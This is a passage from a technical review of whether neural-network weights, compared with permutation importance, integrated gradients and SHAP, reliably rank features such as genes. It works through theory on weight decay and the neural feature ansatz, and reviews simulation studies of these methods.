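Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which eventually removes the floor. For plain gradient descent, it is the same as an L2 penalty. *Minnorm training* (2018) proposes a training method that shrinks the frozen weights, and reports that its networks eventually performed as well as ones without any weights in the frozen subspace. But ordinary weight decay can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay constant of 0.0001, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million, so halving the floor takes about 690,000 steps.

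### How training balances the weights

A defender of first-layer scores could object that the rescaled network is artificial and that training would never produce it. There is good theory behind this objection. Imagine increasing a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 1%. The effect on the prediction error is the same as that of increasing its output weight by 1%, so if $L$ is the error and the units have no constants,

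$$\sum_j v_{uj}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{uj}}=r_u\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_u}.$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight changes at a rate of minus its own derivative. The two sides of the equation then cancel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\sum_j v_{uj}^2-r_u^2\Big)=-2\sum_j v_{uj}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{uj}}+2r_u\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_u}=0.$$

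*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that in ReLU networks of any depth, if all the weights start near zero, the sum of each unit's squared incoming weights stays almost equal to the sum of its squared outgoing weights throughout training. A unit with large incoming weights therefore also has large outgoing weights, so a first-layer score loses little by leaving the outgoing weights out.

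PyTorch's default initialization isn't balanced in this way for a network with 20,000 genes, 64 hidden units and one output. On average, the squares of a hidden unit's incoming weights add up to about 0.33, while its squared output weight is about 0.005. Gradient flow preserves the difference between these two values. If a unit's output weight fell to zero during training, the squares of its incoming weights would still add up to about 0.33, and these weights would all count towards the scores.

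Weight decay corrects the imbalance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect the fit, and *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) notes that the total squared size of its weights is smallest when the incoming and outgoing parts are equal. With a decay constant of $\lambda$, the difference between these parts shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Weight decay also helps with two of the other problem networks, those with cancelling units and those with units that are never on. Such units add to the penalty without improving the fit, so neither kind can exist at a minimum of the penalised error.

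If training with weight decay runs until it converges, the squared first-layer weights even have an exact meaning. Let the penalty be $\lambda/2$ times the sum of all squared weights. At convergence, the derivative of the penalised error is zero for every weight, so $\lambda v_{uj}=-\partial L/\partial v_{uj}$. Multiplying by $v_{uj}$ and adding up over the hidden units gives

$$\sum_u v_{uj}^2=-\frac1\lambda\sum_u v_{uj}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{uj}}=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{dL}{dc_j},$$

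where $c_j$ is a factor, currently 1, that multiplies gene $j$'s value in every patient. The sum of squares is thus proportional to how fast the training error would fall if gene $j$ varied slightly more. It depends only on the function, the data and $\lambda$, so it is the same for any two converged networks that compute the same function. It also has no built-in preference for well-connected genes in a graph-embedded network.

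This formula is one part of a matrix equation in Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. They tested the equation on image classifiers with five hidden layers. The two sides matched closely at convergence, but the correlation between them was low for most of training. An analyst who stops training early to avoid overfitting, as many do with small datasets, can't rely on the equation.

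The formula also applies to squared weights, not absolute values. If one gene has all its weight in one of 64 hidden units and another has its weight spread evenly across all 64, their sums of squares can be equal while the second gene's absolute-weight score is eight times as high. The sum of squares is therefore the better score for a converged network with weight decay.

### The neural feature ansatz

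The broadest defence of first-layer weights is the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that they come to match the network's gradients during training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed it in the form

$$V^\top V\;\propto\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla s(x_i)\,\nabla s(x_i)^\top.$$

The right side is the average gradient outer product over the $n$ training samples. The diagonal entries on the left are each gene's sum of squared first-layer weights, and those on the right are its mean squared gradient. If the ansatz holds in this form, ranking genes by their sums of squared first-layer weights gives the same order as ranking them by mean squared gradient.

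The evidence is strong for the settings that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97. In another face task, the diagonal of the first-layer matrix showed that a network trained to recognise lipstick relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in the test images with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.2.

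Those tests differed from typical omics analyses. In the tabular experiments, the first-layer weights started near zero, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the starting weights before comparing the matrices. They note that a non-zero start "disrupts exact proportionality". The tabular datasets also had about 29 features on average, whereas omics datasets typically have thousands. These results are therefore not evidence for absolute-weight scores from an ordinary network whose weights still include their starting values.

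The ansatz is exact for some linear networks. In one with a single hidden layer and balanced weights, $VV^\top=r^\top r$, and therefore

$$(V^\top V)^2=V^\top(VV^\top)V=V^\top r^\top r\,V=\nabla s\,\nabla s^\top.$$

The first-layer matrix is the square root of the gradient matrix, and the first-layer score ranks genes in the same order as Olden's product. Tansley and colleagues prove that with $L$ layers of weights, the first-layer matrix is the $L$-th root of the gradient matrix if training follows gradient flow from a balanced start. From an unbalanced start, they prove the relation only in the limit of long training with weight decay.

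Taking a root of the gradient matrix can change the ranking when the gradients have several independent directions. Suppose two genes always have equal gradients, with a mean square of 1 each, and a third gene's gradient has a mean square of 0.8 and varies independently of theirs. The square root of the matrix has diagonal entries of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.89, so the third gene moves from last to first.

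Tansley and colleagues show that the ansatz can fail for nonlinear networks even when the fit is perfect. Their example is a network that computes $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ with one hidden unit per feature. Its first-layer matrix is diagonal, but its gradient matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries that remain when the matrix is raised to any power. This disproves the general claim but doesn't affect the feature ranking, because the two features tie in both matrices.

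A counterexample from Boix-Adsera and colleagues does affect the ranking. They trained a network with squared activations to predict $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. All but about one in 100,000 samples had the values (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point, features 3 and 4 have zero gradient, because each is multiplied by the other, which is zero. For the true function, the mean squared gradient of feature 1 is about 24 times that of feature 3. But fitting the rare samples requires larger weights for features 3 and 4, and the cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068. The data are deliberately extreme, and the gradient ranking isn't obviously better, since features 3 and 4 have by far the larger effect when they are present.

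The best recent result in favour of first-layer weights concerns a target that is itself linear. Many different ReLU networks can represent such a target exactly. For example, four hidden units can produce the output $x_1$:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from gene 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight from gene 2 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Output weight | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |

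Units 1 and 2 together contribute $\tfrac12(x_1+3x_2)$, and units 3 and 4 contribute $\tfrac12(x_1-3x_2)$. Gene 2 cancels in the sum but has three times the first-layer score of gene 1, and balancing the layers wouldn't change that ratio. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks with at least four hidden units have infinitely many misaligned solutions of this kind. All of them fit perfectly and have the same gradient matrix, so gradient descent started at any of them would stay there.

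The paper then proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each sample, avoids these solutions if the starting weights are small enough. While the network's output is still close to zero, the updates move every unit's weights towards the relevant direction. The part of each weight vector in that direction soon becomes much larger than the rest, which stays near its starting size. First-layer scores would then be nearly proportional to the true effects. But the proof assumes a linear target, independent normally distributed features, very small starting weights and many more samples than features. Omics data with thousands of correlated genes and a few dozen patients violate at least two of these conditions.

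Other work suggests that the match between weights and gradients is far from automatic. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a weaker requirement than the ansatz, that the two matrices share the same principal directions. The paper concludes that even this depends on the layer and the scale of the weights, and is not "a universal consequence of training".

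The optimiser also affects how reliable weight scores are. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) studied an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser whose steps don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks. In networks trained on targets with known relevant directions, the gradients could line up with those directions without the squared first-layer weights becoming concentrated there. Kumar notes that this doesn't by itself contradict the ansatz, but it means that irrelevant genes can keep high scores after the network has learned to respond mainly to the relevant ones.

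An analyst can check the weight scores by comparing each gene's sum of squared first-layer weights with its mean squared gradient. For 40 patients, this takes 40 gradient calculations, which a standard library can do in seconds. If the two rankings disagree, the gradients better describe how the network responds to these patients.

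## How weight scores did in tests

The counterexamples in the previous section show that weight scores can fail, but not how often they fail in practice. To find out, researchers simulate data in which they decide which features matter, train a model, and compare the ranking from its weights with the known answer. The results depend heavily on how they construct the data.

### Linear and symmetric effects

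The best-known test favours Olden's product. An earlier review had compared eight importance methods on a real ecological dataset, where nobody knew the correct ranking. Olden and colleagues therefore compared the methods on simulated data with relationships they had defined. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for Olden's product and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only Olden's product consistently put all the features in the right order. Garson's algorithm did worst, although it was the method ecologists used most.

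Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion. Fischer argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws, and ran a new simulation designed to avoid them, in which Garson's method did better than Olden's product in every sample.

Both results could be correct if the simulated relationships had different shapes. The summary of the 2004 study describes its relationships as "defined (and consequently known) numeric relationships", so they may or may not have been linear. If they were linear, a score of 0.92 isn't surprising, because Olden's product is close to a feature's weight when the network behaves like a linear model. The test would then show that training worked well enough for this approximation to hold, but it would not support using the product for nonlinear effects.

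In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) tested nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones and correlated inputs. They randomised one input at a time and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. Their method ranked the inputs correctly by importance on all their datasets and did as well as or better than Olden's product. They were testing their own method, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the study gives no reason to prefer the product.

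Omics researchers still use Olden's product. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies it to a network trained on omics data and blood pressure. The paper acknowledges that no importance method is a gold standard, but calls this one "a reliable method". That description is too strong for a nonlinear network, because the simulation results conflict.

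The exclusive-or problem shows how badly the product can do. Measure two features from their midpoints, and let the class be positive when they have opposite signs. This network solves the problem with four ReLU units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from feature 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight from feature 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

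The network's output is $|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|$, which is positive exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs. Olden's product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for feature 1 and −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for feature 2. A third feature with no influence would also score 0, so the ranking couldn't separate it from the two that determine the class. The first-layer score gives features 1 and 2 a value of 1 each and correctly ranks them above the third.

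This happens because of a symmetry, not the particular weights chosen. Reversing the signs of both features leaves the class unchanged, and Olden's products miss effects with this symmetry, as the earlier example of $|x_1|$ showed. A ring-shaped class centred on the midpoint has the same symmetry.

In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) used both problems to test 20 methods of feature selection and interpretation. Each dataset had 1,000 samples, half of them positive. Two features determined the class, and the rest were random decoys with the same distribution. The total number of features ranged from 2 to 2,048. They measured what share of the two relevant features each method ranked in its top two and top four. With 2,048 features, a random ranking would on average place 0.1% of the relevant features in the top two.

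The data contain enough information to identify the correct pair of features, because a computer could check all 2.1 million pairs and probably only the correct one would explain all 1,000 labels by the exclusive-or rule. Most of the methods still struggled. The best overall were TreeSHAP, which divides the predictions of decision trees among the features; mRMR, a statistical filter that trains no classifier; and LassoNet, a neural network that removes features during training. Random forests did much better than the other methods on the ring problem. Passemiers and colleagues concluded that methods based on neural networks were still far from reliable when a few interacting features are hidden among many irrelevant ones.

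The benchmark did not include the first-layer score, Garson's score or Olden's product. The most similar method it included was probably CancelOut, which places one learned weight per feature in front of the network and uses these weights as importance scores. If the relevant features rank low, either the score failed or the network never learned the exclusive-or rule. No score computed from a network that hasn't learned the rule can be expected to find those features, so a low rank is evidence against the score only when the network predicts well on new samples.

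### Accurate predictions with a poor ranking

The simulation in *engGNN* does combine accurate networks with absolute-weight scores. It constructs the data in four steps:

1. Grow a random graph of 250, 500 or 1,000 genes by adding one gene at a time and preferentially connecting it to genes that already have many neighbours.
2. Draw expression values for 5,000 samples, with correlations that follow the graph.
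3. Choose 5%, 10% or 20% of the genes, taking four fifths of them from the more central half of the graph, and add all their direct neighbours. These are the true features.
4. Give each true feature a random coefficient between −5 and 5, add up the contributions, and assign the class by applying a threshold to a function of the sum.

The known answer is the set of genes from step 3. The paper measures each ranking by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random true feature scores higher than a random irrelevant one. A value of 0.50 is chance. These are the results for 1,000 genes when step 3 starts from 10% of them:

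| Model | AUROC for predicting the class | AUROC for finding true features |
|---|---|---|
| engGNN (known graph and tree-based graph) | 0.980 | 0.654 |
| Network with the known graph only | 0.975 | 0.653 |
| Network with a graph from boosted trees | 0.978 | near 0.50 |
| Network with a graph from a random forest | 0.978 | near 0.50 |
| Plain network | 0.970 | near 0.50 |
| Boosted trees | 0.964 | near 0.50 |
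| Random forest | 0.942 | near 0.50 |

The first five models use first-layer scores, and the last two use tree-specific importance scores. The plain network predicted almost as well as the best model, but its feature ranking was little better than a random list, so high accuracy is not evidence that a classifier's top genes are the right ones.

Only the two networks that used the known graph did clearly better than chance. The networks with tree-based graphs used the same kind of score and predicted just as well, so the advantage probably came from the known graph. Step 3 draws most true features from central genes, which tend to have many neighbours, and such genes tend to get higher scores anyway.

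Adding the neighbours in step 3 strengthens this effect. Suppose for simplicity that the initial 10% are a random selection. A gene with $d$ neighbours is then a true feature unless the selection misses both the gene and all its neighbours, so its probability of being one is

$$1-0.9^{\,d+1}.$$

This is 27% for a gene with two neighbours and 89% for a gene with 20. In a large graph of this type, where each new gene is added with one to three connections, ranking genes by their number of neighbours alone would give an AUROC of about 0.63 to 0.66. The preference for central genes should raise it further. The paper doesn't report this estimate, which is inferred from the design, but it means that a ranking without any training might have matched the reported 0.654. The shuffled-label baseline suggested earlier would provide that comparison.

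The neighbours also raise the share of true features well above 10%. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the share of true features when the ranking is random. It describes values of about 0.30 to 0.50 as close to random in the 5% and 10% settings, so probably between a third and a half of the genes were true features. That is a far larger share than in a search for 50 disease genes among 20,000.

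The description of step 4 suggests that the problem was also less nonlinear than intended. Step 4 rescales the sum to a value $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, computes $e^{\varphi}+\varphi^2$, and assigns the positive class if the result exceeds 0.6. This expression is never below 1, so the rule as printed would make every sample positive, and the actual simulation must have used a different scale or threshold. If only the threshold or the scale of the result differed, the rule is equivalent to a threshold on the original sum, because the expression always rises with $\varphi$. The boundary between the classes is then linear. Logistic regression would suit a linear boundary, but it was not among the seven models.

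The true features were hard to find even though the boundary was linear, most likely because a classifier can use genes correlated with a true feature in its place. About a tenth of the true features also had coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5, so they had little effect on the class but counted as much as the others in the evaluation. Both explanations fit the poor results of the tree-based scores, which don't depend on weights. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence against trusting an accurate classifier's feature ranking than against weight scores in particular.

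A shortage of samples is a less likely explanation, because the feature-to-sample ratio of 0.2 came from 1,000 features and 5,000 samples, 4,000 of them for training. A typical omics study has more features than samples.

### Weights compared with class means

The remaining tests concern linear classifiers, which have no hidden units to complicate the weights. In *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*, Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018) trained a linear softmax classifier on brain scans. They called it a neural network, but it had no hidden layer. The features were 28,586 voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain image.

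The experimenters built their simulations from real scans of 21 people watching film clips. They shuffled the voxels within each scan and the scans between five classes, which removed any real relation between the scans and their classes. They then added a weak signal, with a mean of 0.05 or 0.07 and a variance of 1, to chosen voxels. These voxels made up between 1% and 20% of the image, depending on the class, and many belonged to more than one class. Because the experimenters had placed the signal themselves, they knew which voxels a correct importance map should contain.

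They compared four scores:

- the weight itself
- the weight multiplied by the voxel's value
- the change in the classifier's output after removing the voxel
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs

The researchers trained the classifier 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times with shuffled class labels to see how large each score gets by chance. They then counted how often each voxel passed a 1% significance threshold.

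All four scores located the signal, whereas t-tests on single voxels found no significant differences, even without correction for multiple testing. But the weights produced too many false positives. Gotsopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the weights come entirely from the training data. The other scores also use scans of a person the classifier hasn't seen. The researchers used no penalty on the weights, and with 2,000 training scans and 28,586 voxels, many different sets of weights could fit the data.

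A short calculation suggests another way to see the difference. The second score is $w_jx_j$, and its average over the scans of class $c$ is

$$w_{cj}\,\bar{x}_{cj},$$

where $\bar{x}_{cj}$ is the average value of voxel $j$ in that class. If a voxel carries no signal, this average is close to zero, so even a large accidental weight produces a small score. The other two scores behave similarly, because removing a voxel from a linear model changes the class score by exactly $w_{cj}x_j$. The three alternatives are therefore close relatives, and their agreement doesn't amount to three independent confirmations.

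These false positives were probably not suppressors, because shuffling the voxels separately in each scan destroys the correlations between them and leaves no shared noise to cancel. Real scans have such correlations, so weights could produce more false positives there than in the simulation.

Language researchers have tested absolute weights on a different kind of feature, the neurons in a language model. The model represents each word in a sentence by the numerical values of these neurons. To find out which neurons carry information about grammar, researchers train a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as tense from these values. In 2019, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues proposed ranking the neurons by the probe's absolute weights. In their own tests, they trained probes on selected neurons and switched neurons off, and the results suggested that the method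 finds important neurons. They also found that the information was spread unevenly over many neurons.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared ranking neurons by absolute weight with two other rankings. One comes from a probe that assumes neuron values are normally distributed and selects neurons one at a time by how much they improve its predictions. The other uses no probe and ranks neurons by the absolute difference between their class means. The main experiments covered 156 combinations of language, property and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical properties and three layers of a multilingual model with 768 neurons per layer.

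No one knows the correct ranking of these neurons, so Antverg and Belinkov used two indirect tests. In the first, they trained a classifier on only the top neurons of each ranking. With a small set of neurons, the linear probe did better using the normal-distribution ranking than using its own ranking by absolute weights. With larger sets, the absolute-weight ranking did better. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both.

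A good result on this test can come from the classifier rather than the ranking. In some combinations, the normal-distribution probe predicted better from randomly chosen neurons, or even from those at the bottom of a ranking, than the linear probe did from its own top-ranked neurons. The same problem can arise when a laboratory validates a list of 50 genes by training a new classifier on them. High accuracy is weak evidence for the list unless the same type of classifier does clearly worse with random lists of 50 genes.

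The second test measured whether the language model itself used the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov shifted the values of the top neurons towards those typical of another grammatical form, for example from present to past tense, and checked whether the model then predicted the same word in a different form. A change from "makes" to "made" counted as a success, but a change to "prepared" did not. They increased the number of shifted neurons until the success rate levelled off. Averaging their main results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender over the three layers gives:

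| Ranking | Success rate | Neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute probe weights | 32% | 79 |
| Normal-distribution probe | 25% | 96 |
| Mean difference | 36% | 44 |

The paper concludes that the mean-difference ranking is best at selecting neurons the model uses. It did better than absolute weights on average, but absolute weights had the higher success rate in four of the nine cases, including all three for English tense. In a second language model, the two rankings did about equally well.

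The test also favors the mean-difference ranking, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. When the researchers set the selected neurons to zero instead, they found no clear differences between the rankings, but that test also had problems. In the second layer, about 400 of the 768 neurons could usually be set to zero without affecting the output. A fairer comparison would shift every selected neuron by the same number of standard deviations toward the other grammatical form.

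## Permutation importance and attribution methods compared with weights

An analyst can also measure a feature's importance without looking at the weights, by changing the feature and seeing how the model's error or output changes. Permutation importance and refitting use the error and give one number per feature. The gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values describe the output for one patient at a time, so an analyst has to average them over patients to rank the features. In a linear model, each method reduces to a short formula that contains the weight.

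### Two ways to measure the loss of a feature

Permutation importance is the rise in a trained model's error after an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the samples. The procedure is:

1. Measure the model's error on a set of samples.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ and leave all other features in place.
3. Measure the error of the same model again and subtract the original error.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

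Suppose the model is linear and minimises the mean squared error without a penalty. Shuffling changes each prediction by $w_j(x_j'-x_j)$, where $x_j'$ is a value from a randomly chosen patient. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice the variance. The model's original errors are uncorrelated with the features, so they add nothing. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that the average result on the training data is

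$$2w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j).$$

If the features are standardised, permutation importance therefore ranks them in exactly the same order as the absolute weight, however strongly they are correlated.

Refitting asks what a new model could do without the feature:

1. Train a model on all the features and measure its error.
2. Delete feature $j$ and train again from the start.
3. Subtract the first error from the second.

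The remaining features can now take over part of the deleted feature's role. For the same linear model, the training error rises by

$$w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j\mid x_{-j}),$$

where the second factor is the variance of feature $j$ that a linear prediction from the other features leaves unexplained.

A gene with a weight of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the only other gene has a permutation importance of 2. Refitting the model without that gene increases the error by only 0.36, because the other gene explains 64% of its variance. Part of the gap comes from the factor of 2, which arises because shuffling gives the model wrong values instead of removing the gene. The rest comes from the correlation. Permutation importance measures how strongly the fitted function responds to the gene, while refitting measures how much prediction would worsen without it.

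### Three ways to explain one patient's score

As before, the gradient of a linear model is $w_j$ for every patient. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also takes account of how far the patient is from a reference point:

1. Choose a baseline $b$, such as a patient with average values for every gene.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the patient and compute the gradient at many points along the way.
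3. Average the gradients for feature $j$ and multiply by the distance between the patient's value and the baseline value.

In symbols, the attribution is

$$(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the patient's input, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's difference from baseline. Twenty to 300 gradient calculations per patient are enough to approximate the result. A linear model has the same gradient at every point, so feature $j$ receives a score of $w_j(x_j-b_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ is the patient's value, and $b_j$ is the baseline value.

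Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs and add the features one at a time:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with all of them absent, then set each in turn to the patient's value.
3. Credit each feature with the change in the output when it joins.
4. Average the credits over all orderings, or over a random sample of them, since $p$ features have $p!$ orderings.

A model can't run with a feature missing, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, commonly takes these values from other examples in the data, as if the features were independent. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is then $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean.

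The similarity between the last two formulas follows from two properties that the methods share. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if a patient's attributions add up to the patient's output minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one point or a whole dataset. They call it linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For a model $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$, any method with both properties must give feature $j$ the attribution

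$$f_j(x_j)-\mathrm{E}\,f_j(X_j),$$

where the average runs over the baseline.

The same formula applies to the earlier example of a gene with the effect $|x_1|$, for which Olden's product was 0. The table compares this gene with the one in the linear example. The comparison assumes that both genes are standardised and normally distributed, that the nonlinear gene is independent of the others, and that the outcome is $|x_1|$ plus random noise. The last three rows are for a patient whose value is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, with the mean as baseline.

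| Method | Formula for a linear model | Linear gene, weight 1, correlation 0.8 | Gene with effect $\lvert x_1\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | $2w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ | 2 | 0.73 |
| Refitting | $w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j\mid x_{-j})$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gradient | $w_j$ | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | $w_j(x_j-b_j)$ | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP, independent features | $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ | −1.5 | 0.70 |

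The two values of 0.36 agree only by coincidence. The second is the variance of $|x_1|$, which is $1-2/\pi$, and permutation importance is twice that. The SHAP value is 1.5 minus 0.80, the average of $|x_1|$.

All five methods detect the gene with the effect $|x_1|$, but its scores can cancel when averaged over patients. Its gradient is 1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half, so the signed average is 0. Signed SHAP values also average to zero in every linear model, because the average of $x_j-\bar x_j$ is zero. A ranking should therefore use the average of the absolute values. In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value of a standardised, normally distributed gene is $0.80\,|w_j|$, so the ranking again matches the order of the absolute weights.

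Integrated gradients and Shapley values diverge more when features interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two values, as it might be for a protein complex limited by its scarcer component. The baseline is (0, 0) and the patient's values are 1 and 3. The first value is always the smaller along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. The Shapley calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. The output rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature is second in half the orderings, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

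### Shuffling creates impossible samples

Hooker and Mentch point out that, in a model that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1. Features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. With linear regression, the features ranked in order of their coefficients. With random forests and neural networks, features 1 and 2 ranked above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

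A second simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on feature 1, but feature 2 was correlated with feature 1. Far from the data, the random forest's predictions varied with both features, because each tree averages the nearest training samples there. Neural networks trained on different samples also gave widely different predictions in these regions. Shuffling tests the model in the same regions, so feature 2 appears to matter. A linear model doesn't have this problem if the true relationship is linear, because the same relationship holds far from the data.

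Conditional permutation avoids impossible samples by drawing a feature's new values from its distribution given the patient's other features. For the linear model above, the importance becomes $2w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j\mid x_{-j})$, or 0.72 for the example gene. This is exactly twice the increase in error when the model is refitted without the gene.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose a practical way to shuffle a feature that accounts for its dependence on the others. They use ranks to convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict the feature being tested from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the new samples follow the true distribution if the features depend on each other the way jointly normal variables do (a Gaussian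 copula).

Their test on Boston house prices shows how large the error from ordinary shuffling can be. A linear regression with interaction terms explained 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220. The prices have a variance of only 84, so always predicting the average price would have given a much smaller error. With restricted shuffling, the feature's importance fell to 0.72. A second restricted method, which replaces each feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff, gave 54. The random forest's scores changed much less.

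The gap between 0.72 and 54 means that conditional importance depends heavily on how the analyst models the relations between features. These relations are especially hard to model in omics data. With 20,000 genes and 40 patients, an unpenalised regression can predict every gene perfectly from the others in the training data, which leaves no variation to shuffle and gives every gene a conditional importance of zero. Refitting without one gene also fails, because a classifier that fits 40 patients perfectly with 20,000 genes can almost certainly do so with 19,999.

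Researchers also disagree about which ranking is correct. Hooker and Mentch judge the shuffled rankings against the coefficients, by which features 1 and 2 should tie with features 3 to 5. Borgonovo and colleagues use the same simulation but treat conditional importance as the truth. For features 1 and 2, it is 0.1667 without correlation, which is the value of $2w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ for a uniform feature, and 0.0332 with a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the two features rank below one with a coefficient of only 0.5. Both standards are legitimate, because the coefficients describe the function and conditional importance describes the information that a feature adds to the others.

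### Features that hide one another

Suppose a model's only features are two genes, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Removing one gene and refitting raises the mean squared error by 0.36. Removing both raises it by the variance of their sum, which is 3.6. An analyst who added the two separate scores would put the pair's importance at 0.72, a fifth of the true value. If the genes were exact copies, each separate score would be zero.

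Ordinary permutation importance doesn't fall with correlation as long as the weights stay the same, but a penalty changes the weights. In the earlier L2 example, a gene's weight fell from 0.30 to 0.055 when nine exact copies were added. Permutation importance is proportional to the squared weight, so the copies dilute it more than they dilute the absolute weight. It falls by a factor of about 30, from 0.36 to 0.012, while the weight falls by a factor of about 5.5. An uncorrelated gene with a third of the original gene's effect has a permutation importance of 0.04 and ranks above all ten identical genes.

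The remedy is to shuffle or remove the whole group at once. Shuffling then moves the group's values together from one patient to another, which preserves the relations within the group. For the ten copies, this gives a joint importance far above that of the uncorrelated gene. Hooker and Mentch write that the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features jointly and then retrain the model. They note that the joint value can't be worked out from the scores of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for attributions to groups.

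A biologist could define the groups by clustering the genes or by using known pathways. The definition affects the result, and the biologist can't tell from a group's score which of its genes matter.

### Absent features and baselines

The substitute values in SHAP raise the same problem as shuffling. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that Shapley calculations could produce artefacts, because they mix values from the patient and the baseline into inputs unlike anything in the training data. Borgonovo and colleagues found such artefacts in the Boston regression. For a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, with a predicted price of 6.0 thousand, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448 thousand. Some of the mixed inputs used to calculate it had predicted prices around minus one million dollars. Completeness does not prevent such artefacts, because it requires only that the attributions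 have the right total, and large negative values for another feature can cancel a large positive one.

The alternative is to fill in absent features with values that fit the present ones, but this gives credit to features that the model ignores. For example, suppose a model's output is the value of gene 1, which has a correlation of 0.8 with gene 2. If gene 2 is added first, it raises the expected output to 0.8 times its own value, because a high gene 2 suggests a high gene 1. If it is added second, it changes nothing. For a patient whose values are both 1, the Shapley values are 0.6 for gene 1 and 0.4 for gene 2. With independent substitutes they are 1 and 0. An engineer would call the 0.4 an error, but a biologist looking for genes associated with the output might accept it. A report of SHAP values should state which version it used.

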